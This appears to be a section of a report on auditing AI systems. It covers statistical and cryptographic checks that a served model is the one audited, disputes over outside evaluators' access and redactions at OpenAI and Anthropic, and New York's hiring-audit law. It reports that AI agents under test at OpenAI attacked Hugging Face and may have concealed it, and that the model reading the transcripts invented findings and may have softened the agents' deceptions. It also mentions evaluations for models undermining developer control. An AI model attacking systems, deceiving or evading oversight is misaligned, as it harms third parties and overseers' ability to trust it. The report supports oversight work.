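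The disguise is imperfect, because the earlier replies in each conversation still come from another model. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of conversations and found that the judging models' scores still depended on which model family had written the originals. Simulations also repeat only what users have already done, so they don't fully answer Steinhardt's point.

### Auditing the wrong thing

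A model may be only part of the system people use, even if it behaves identically in tests and in use. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of "abstraction error", in which an auditor examines something partial or simplified and treats the findings as true of the whole system or company.

An auditor may see only the best-behaved system. A company might submit its main chatbot with every filter switched on, while also selling direct access to the same model with fewer filters. It may also use a more powerful model internally and never submit that model for an audit because it isn't released.

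The same error has occurred with a benchmark rather than an audit, on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. In April 2025 Meta released the weights of a model called Llama 4 Maverick. An entry under the Maverick name had taken second place on the leaderboard, but it was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. Meta's announcement called the entry experimental, but the site's operators said the company should have made the difference clearer. When the version people could download was added to the ranking, it came 32nd.

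Configuration drift occurs when the audited system gradually changes into a different one. The bank might lower its cut-off from an 8% chance of default to 6%, or the software company might retrain the model. A chatbot's operator can rewrite its standing instructions in minutes. According to Brundage and colleagues, such changes can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. If the audit of the lending system assumed an 8% cut-off, the finding about approval rates would expire the day the bank changed the cut-off.

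Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together. Suppose the lending model treats a missing credit history as a sign of risk, which worked well on past loans. The credit bureau's software correctly leaves the history blank for anyone who has recently arrived in the country. Each part passes its own audit, but together they deny loans to most newcomers.

The fourth error is a mismatch of security boundaries, where the auditor examines the protections around one part of a company but what needs protecting is also kept in another. For example, an auditor might confirm that nobody can copy the model's weights from the servers that handle customer requests, but that is of little use if hundreds of employees can copy them from the research computers.

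An auditor can reduce most of these errors by asking to see more of the company. Checking whether the company has changed the model since the audit is a more technical problem, and researchers have developed several methods for it.

### Comparing two samples of replies

Many businesses use a language model through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on someone else's computers. They can't see which model processes their requests. A provider might replace the model with a retrained version, or save money by storing its weights with fewer digits, a technique called quantization.

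Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a statistical test for such changes. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the API, and collects several replies from each. Because chatbots choose their words partly at random, two honest samples will differ. The test therefore asks whether replies from different samples differ more than replies from the same sample do. It measures the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token, and then calculates

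distance = (average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

In a small example, each sample has two replies. The trusted copy writes "the bank is open" and "the bank is closed", which match in three of four words, a similarity of 0.75. The API writes "a bank was open" and "a bank was closed", which also have a similarity of 0.75. Across the samples, two of the four pairs match in two words and the other two match in one, so the average similarity is 0.375. The distance is 0.75 + 0.75 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.75. If both samples came from the same model, the distance would be zero on average.

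Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy. To check whether chance could explain it, the auditor can pool all the replies, then repeatedly split them at random into two new samples and recalculate the distance. If the original distance is larger than almost all the recalculated distances, the two sources probably differ.

The researchers first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each. It typically detected quantization or a hidden watermark in the text 77.4% of the time. It also usually detected that a model had received a little extra training, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It always detected when one model had replaced another, except within the Llama family, where it did so about three times in four.

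They then tested 31 commercial services that nine companies were offering in the summer of 2024, all supposedly running one of four Llama models. Each test cost less than a dollar. The test flagged 11 of the services, including all of Perplexity's. By chance, it should have flagged fewer than one. Some of the services were further from the published model than a different model would have been. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the companies whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says that he did the work in his role at Stanford.

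A flagged service differs from the reference but is not necessarily worse. On programming problems, services at a larger distance from the reference tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate. A pass is also limited evidence, because the test misses some changes and covers only the prompts the auditor chose. If a retrained lending assistant behaved differently only towards people with foreign qualifications, a test with passages from Wikipedia might not reveal it.

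The auditor of a closed-source model usually has no trusted copy to compare with the public service. But the auditor can save replies from the audit and compare them with the public service's replies a month later. The auditor would then know when to look again, though not whether the company had a good reason for a change. This works only if the developer gives the auditor the same settings as its customers. Otherwise, a harmless difference in settings could look like a new model.

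Later methods use more information. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one reply to each prompt from the API and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model. It ranks the API's reply among the others by the probability the trusted copy assigns to its words. If both models are the same, the API's reply is equally likely to land at any rank, so an auditor who repeatedly finds it near one end has reason to suspect that they differ. The test needs the trusted copy's word probabilities, which an outsider doesn't have for a closed model.

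*DiFR* uses the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. If the auditor and the provider share the seed, the auditor can repeat the calculation and compare the replies word for word, instead of comparing two sets of possible replies. Small numerical differences between computers can still occasionally change a word, so the method has to allow for them.

For AI agents, the choice of tool may matter more than the wording of a reply. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of distance to these choices. If, for a particular request, the original agent uses a web search 70% of the time and a calculator 30%, while the agent behind the API uses each half the time, the squared distance is (0.7 − 0.5)² + (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.08. With enough samples, this test can detect any difference in how often the agents choose each tool, but only for the requests it includes.

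### Fingerprints, secure hardware and proofs

Statistical tests infer from the replies which model is running. Cryptographic methods aim to establish it directly, but they require the company's cooperation.

The simplest check uses a fingerprint of the weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, which serves as the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string. An auditor can record the fingerprint of the audited weights and compare it with the fingerprint of the file the company uses later. The company can publish the fingerprint without giving away the weights.

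A fingerprint shows whether a file has changed, but not by how much. In the small lending model, changing the postcode weight from 0 to −3 produces a completely new fingerprint, but so does changing the income weight from 2 to 2.0001, which affects almost nobody. The statistical distance gives some idea of how much has changed. A fingerprint also covers only the files used to make it, so the auditor should fingerprint the cut-off, the filters and the standing instructions as well. The company could also show the auditor the right file while using a different one to answer its customers. Elon Musk has said outsiders will be able to check X against its published code, but matching files would not be enough unless those outsiders also knew what the servers were running.

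Secure hardware can supply that link. Some processors contain an enclave, a protected area whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip calculates the program's fingerprint when the program loads into the enclave, then signs that fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer installed. An outsider can check the signature to learn which program is running.

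In audits, the developer often doesn't want to reveal its weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions, since the developer could train on them. In 2026, the institute AVERI used an enclave to keep both private. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests. Google and AVERI first approved the code that would run. The encrypted weights and questions then entered an enclave at Google, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute did a separate evaluation with its own private questions.

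The pilot worked with a commercial model, although a small one. Running a model in an enclave usually costs only a little more than running it normally. But the pilot established only what ran during the test. To know that customers get the same model, an auditor would need attestations from every server that customers use. The method also requires trusting the chip and its maker, and security researchers have broken the protection of several earlier generations of such hardware.

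A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics rather than trust in a chip. The company first publishes a fingerprint of its weights. With each answer, it supplies a proof of a statement such as "weights with this fingerprint give this application a score of −2". Roughly, the company turns every step of the calculation into equations and encodes them so that a single false step would corrupt most of the encoding. A verifier who checks a few randomly chosen points would almost certainly detect the corruption. The verifier learns that the statement is true but nothing else about the weights.

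Producing the proof takes far more work than producing the answer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by MobileNet, an image classifier small enough for a phone, and they considered such methods too slow for large language models. Progress has been quick, and in 2024 the developers of zkLLM reported proofs in under 15 minutes for a language model with 13 billion weights. That is still far too slow for a popular chatbot to prove every reply, and many commercial models are probably much larger. An auditor could instead ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen replies after the company had sent them, so that the company could not know in advance which ones would be checked. Proving every decision is much more realistic for the bank's lending model, which has only a few dozen inputs.

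A proof of this kind, like the proofs of procedural regularity that Kroll and colleagues proposed, guarantees that the calculation was done correctly but not that the rule is a good one. If the auditor overlooked an unfair weight, the bank could attach a valid proof to every refusal that resulted from it.

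## Who decides what outside auditors of leading AI companies may see and publish?

Fingerprints, secure hardware, cryptographic proofs and most other evidence an outside auditor might want all depend on the company's cooperation. Some laws now require audits, but the leading AI companies still settle many of the details in private contracts. These contracts can determine which models the auditor sees, how long the work lasts and what the company may cut from the report. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees these terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

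### Four levels of assurance

An auditor's approval of a company doesn't by itself show whether the auditor spent a week with a chatbot or a year with the company's records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how thorough an audit was. The levels range from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous checking of a whole company, and auditors take less on trust at higher levels.

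| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| 2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | Risks across the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
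| 3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Risks across the full range of systems and processes, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Does not depend on the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

Suppose the company that sells the lending model tells an auditor that it removed applicants' sex from the training data. At level 1, the auditor might test the model and report the results assuming this is true. At level 2, the auditor could inspect the data and question the engineers. A level 4 auditor would have to detect a false claim even if the company had prepared a fake dataset and told its engineers to lie. No existing tool makes this possible. Even AVERI's secure enclave covered only the model that ran during the test.

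Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. But the proposal's levels are useful for judging those organisations' own work, and METR's recent investigations are among the best documented.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. OpenAI allowed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

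Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI had requested one of these questions, whether the hacking test itself contributed to the behaviour. It also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July.

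The agreement left out related incidents before and after those dates, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation. It also left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A customer or regulator deciding whether to trust OpenAI might care most about these matters.

About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done, but they couldn't change its instructions to see whether it would attack again. They also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's servers and had to request what they needed.

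OpenAI granted more access as the work went on. It had planned for a two-day visit and initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the last visit it provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. It selected these by whether the agent had used the agents' main messaging channel. METR says the return visits led it to expand and revise its report significantly.

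The team then checked the larger set for completeness by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any auditor can use this kind of check when a company chooses the data, though here OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

The transcripts contained far too much text for three people to read. METR reports that many ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 3 million, about 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly 3 billion words, which would take one person almost a century to read at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week. The investigators therefore had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

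This was a serious weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol once missed a large amount of data and another time invented differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, so it may have made their deceptions sound more innocent. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

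OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the public report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. METR states that, apart from the redactions marked in the report, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers can therefore see where important information was removed, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

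### What Anthropic removed

Redaction had a much larger effect on METR's next major investigation. For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys, computing and staffing figures, and performance data for released and unreleased models. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

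They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. The team's other evidence matters a great deal, because the low end of that range would be unremarkable and the high end alarming.

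METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did this because the details were confidential and could help rival developers speed up their own work. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but says that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential details.

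Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of how a company sped up its research could help competitors do the same, and people who fear that AI is advancing too quickly would also have reason not to publish it. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts could contribute most when the evidence is that ambiguous, but the redactions prevent them from examining it.

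METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The amount a company redacts is a poor measure of an audit's openness. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the same company report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked their review altogether, but it redacted nothing. However, they based the review solely on the internal version of the report, so they had far fewer secrets to reveal than the team that spent 11 weeks on the acceleration study.

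### The promise of employee-level access

While METR was working on the acceleration study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making such access routine. In an essay on 12 September, he urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly and suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies to confirm that they were doing so. Krywko reports that Anthropic's evaluators would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

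Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models scheme against their developers, gave the main technical argument for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside evaluators have usually tested the finished model shortly before its release. But a company may use a model internally long before then, and the danger can depend on how well the company monitors it. The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument, since most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. An auditor who tested only finished products would not have seen that model.

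Neither promise specified who would make the final decision about a report's contents. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. In September, Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had spoken of "editorial independence".

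Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of this account. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and publications, but that it reserved the right to check and approve what new firms wrote until they were familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting the power to approve entire reports. Its usual practice is to cut confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers if the cuts are substantial. One of Reuters' sources said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

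Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. By then, both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluation in a White House accord.

A company can also refuse to give an evaluator any access. Three days before Amodei's essay, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute did later test Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, but an evaluator that tests only some of a company's models can't say much about the company as a whole.

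### OpenAI's pilot and Apollo's complaint

On 16 November, OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Under OpenAI's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), evaluators get "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, and saved copies of models from different points in training.

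The assignments are narrow. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever earns high scores. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

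Apollo planned to send six people for four months, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. They would look for attempts by models to undermine their developer's control. As quoted by Mowshowitz, the plan was to assess four claims:

- training did not encourage such attempts;
- demanding tests do not provoke them;
- models have not made any during internal use;
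- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. The evaluators can publish what they learn from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

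That rule protects readers from office gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company influence over the evidence that auditors may need most. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that managers ignored a warning, and no document records it. If OpenAI won't confirm the story, the evaluator can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but not what the engineer said.

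Several observers thought the pilot fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators and was glad OpenAI had started at all, but noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

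By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about what their agreement covered. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

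If Meinke is right, the restriction would be severe. Only the first of Apollo's four claims is about training, and even that claim covers more than a single part of one model's training. Apollo could hardly say whether models had attempted subversion during internal use without seeing records of that use. The announced terms don't settle the dispute. They provided for access to "selected" models and training data in the first stage, which leaves OpenAI a lot of room to choose what to share. Apollo had said earlier that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, and Transluce also said that its access was not "employee-level", as EconoTimes reports.

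The public knows about the disagreement partly because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. That right makes it harder for a company to present a narrow check as a broad one, though it doesn't give the evaluator more data.

### Trade secrets that are also evidence

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Anthropic argues that parts of it could help malicious actors and that other parts, such as details of computing and training, are commercially sensitive. An evaluator who finds a way round a chatbot's safeguards against weapons questions should not publish the method. It may also be sensible to wait before publishing problems that a company can fix. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published in September included time to fix problems before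 evaluators publish them. A delay protects users when the problem is a security hole, but when a chatbot misleads people, it leaves them relying on the chatbot without knowing about the problem.

The companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Reuters reports that they discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the ban applied to whole organisations, METR could not assess both Anthropic and OpenAI, as it now does, and qualified auditors are already scarce. A ban on individuals would cause fewer problems. Having employees watch is more troubling, because engineers may be less frank in front of a colleague and the company would learn which problems the evaluators were pursuing.

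The hardest cases arise when a company's secrets are also the evidence about risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the two can overlap, which leads to arguments and redactions. An auditor can usually report that a chatbot gives dangerous advice without revealing how the company trained it. But METR's study of Anthropic examined the speed of the company's research, so much of the best evidence was bound to be commercially valuable.

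Brundage and colleagues suggest compromises between publication and total secrecy for such cases. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise or analyse material that no outsider may read, although METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol is a reason for caution. The public could get a redacted report, while the company's board and in some cases a regulator got the full text. The regulator could then check whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, even if rival companies never saw it.

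Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, argues in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might escape human control. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to work like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can.

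Cotra gives three reasons. Companies could learn from one another's safety practices, which they find hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who don't profit from faster progress, could join the debate about standards. And outsiders could judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

This is persuasive for evidence about monitoring or about how a model behaves. It is less persuasive for evidence about how to train models faster, because Anthropic says it wants to prevent competitors from learning that. Cotra accepts that some redaction is necessary. The essay describes the Hugging Face report as fairly close to the ideal, and says that a careful reader can interpret it about as well as Cotra can. Outsiders could not claim to interpret the acceleration study that well.

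Other critics think a right to redact defeats the purpose of an outside audit. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Amodei's rule against removing unfavourable findings only partly addresses these objections, because a company can leave a finding in place and remove the evidence that makes it credible.

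Chiodo and Edwards also object to embedding auditors in the company. Auditors who have a desk there and join its Friday drinks may find it difficult to criticise people who have almost become friends, and Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". This objection is in tension with Chiodo's view that auditors need access to people above all, because an evaluator who questions engineers for months will almost certainly get to know them. Shorter visits and regular rotation of evaluators would reduce the risk, but new evaluators would know less about the company.

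### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company's money has a reason to please that company. The best-known example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the American energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Enron collapsed in late 2001 after revealing that it had overstated its profits for years, and Andersen soon collapsed too.

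Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the Houston partners who handled the account depended on it much more than the firm did. Checking that a fee is small compared with the auditor's total income is therefore not enough, because the people responsible for the audit may still be unwilling to risk losing the client.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies still pay their own auditors, but at those listed on the stock market, a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, now hires and pays the auditor. The act bars the auditor from selling the company many kinds of consulting and requires the partner in charge to hand over to someone else after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can punish them.

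Leading AI companies and their evaluators have so far made up their own rules. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

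Goodfire's role at OpenAI raises a question like the one about Andersen's consulting, because a company that helps to improve a model is poorly placed to give an independent opinion of the result, however valuable its work may be. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work and will use it to improve safety, though Goodfire will publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz writes that this looks much like ordinary contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

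Brundage and colleagues propose adopting several safeguards from finance. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would keep companies from shopping around for the most accommodating auditor. They also propose a nonprofit modelled on the accounting oversight board, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. OpenAI's pilot already has rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods, but OpenAI wrote those rules and chose the evaluators they apply to.

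Rules about money would not make auditors sceptical enough. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in bank deposits probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade, and for several years had accepted documents from a trustee instead of asking the bank directly. AI evaluators face the same temptation to accept secondhand evidence whenever a company selects the data and vouches for it. METR tried to avoid that mistake by checking 100 messages, but it could not get the data from a source other than OpenAI, whereas EY could have called the bank.

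Pooled funding could weaken the financial tie. If every developer paid into a common fund and an independent body assigned the auditors, an auditor who published a harsh report would not lose the fee. But no method of payment would remove the pressure on auditors as long as the company can refuse to let them back in. METR acknowledges this pressure, even though it took no payment. Its work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and its investigators at OpenAI knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

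## Do legal audit requirements produce informative audits?

A company can end a voluntary audit by not inviting the auditor back, but a law can take that option away. How much people learn from a required audit depends on what the auditor must examine, what the auditor may see and what the public gets to read. Lawmakers have made very different choices on all three for hiring tools, social media platforms and the most advanced AI models.

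### New York City's hiring law

The best-documented case is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. It bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial products.

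The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies the calculation. The auditor works out what share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group the tool selects, and compares it with the group that does best:

impact ratio = (group's selection rate) / (selection rate of the most-selected group)

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. That is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but the employer may keep using the tool because Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their ratios and sets no minimum.

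The ratio doesn't show whether the men and women were equally qualified, or whether the people the tool preferred turned out to be better at the job. The law also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer can comply without learning how the tool treats older or disabled applicants.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it. The published audit would report an impact ratio of 1, meaning no difference between the sexes. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight of them are men, 8% of men and 2% of women get interviews, a ratio of 0.25.

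The rules specify little about what the auditor may see, and Cen and Alur point out that the auditor largely decides how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools from software vendors, and Wright and colleagues report that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's system or training data. The city made employers responsible for the audit because it has no power over vendors based elsewhere.

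### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Employers and vendors had published these audits in 44 reports. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. If every group's scores come from the same function, the groups will look about equal regardless of how the tool treats people.

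Audits based on real records had problems too. Auditors may pool data from many employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Because employers set different cut-off scores, the pooled results may not match that employer's own. Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate.

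The most common problem was that applicants had not stated their race or sex. This affected 83% of the audits, and Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference it could make. Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, and another 500 applicants don't state their sex. If all 500 were women, the tool could have selected none of them or all of them:

300 / 1,500 ≤ women's selection rate ≤ 800 / 1,500

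The rate is therefore between 20% and 53%. Dividing it by the 40% rate for men gives an impact ratio between 0.5 and 1.33. When Gerchick and colleagues calculated this range for the published audits that disclosed how much data was missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure assumes the missing applicants all belong to one group, which is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

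### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Employers must post a summary of the audit on their own websites, and the city keeps no central collection of these summaries. In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that are supposed to tell applicants about the tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

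The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of its own staff, so two employers can use the same tool and only one may need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets these criteria. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the rest are violating the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

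Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help the plaintiffs. In *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), several auditors said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. Auditors also said that, in their experience, many and perhaps most of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. One would expect this if employers published mainly good results, but it doesn't prove that they did.

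Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This can't be compared directly with the 2.3% figure, which is a share of individual ratios, not of audits. The 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues studied contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they are scattered at random, about half of all reports that size will include at least one. Neither figure covers tools whose audits nobody published.

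### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who reviews how public bodies do their work, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the responsible city department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The staff also phoned the city's information line with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the city told one caller to complain to the employer.

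The department's commissioner told the city council in June 2025 that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new money for the work (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

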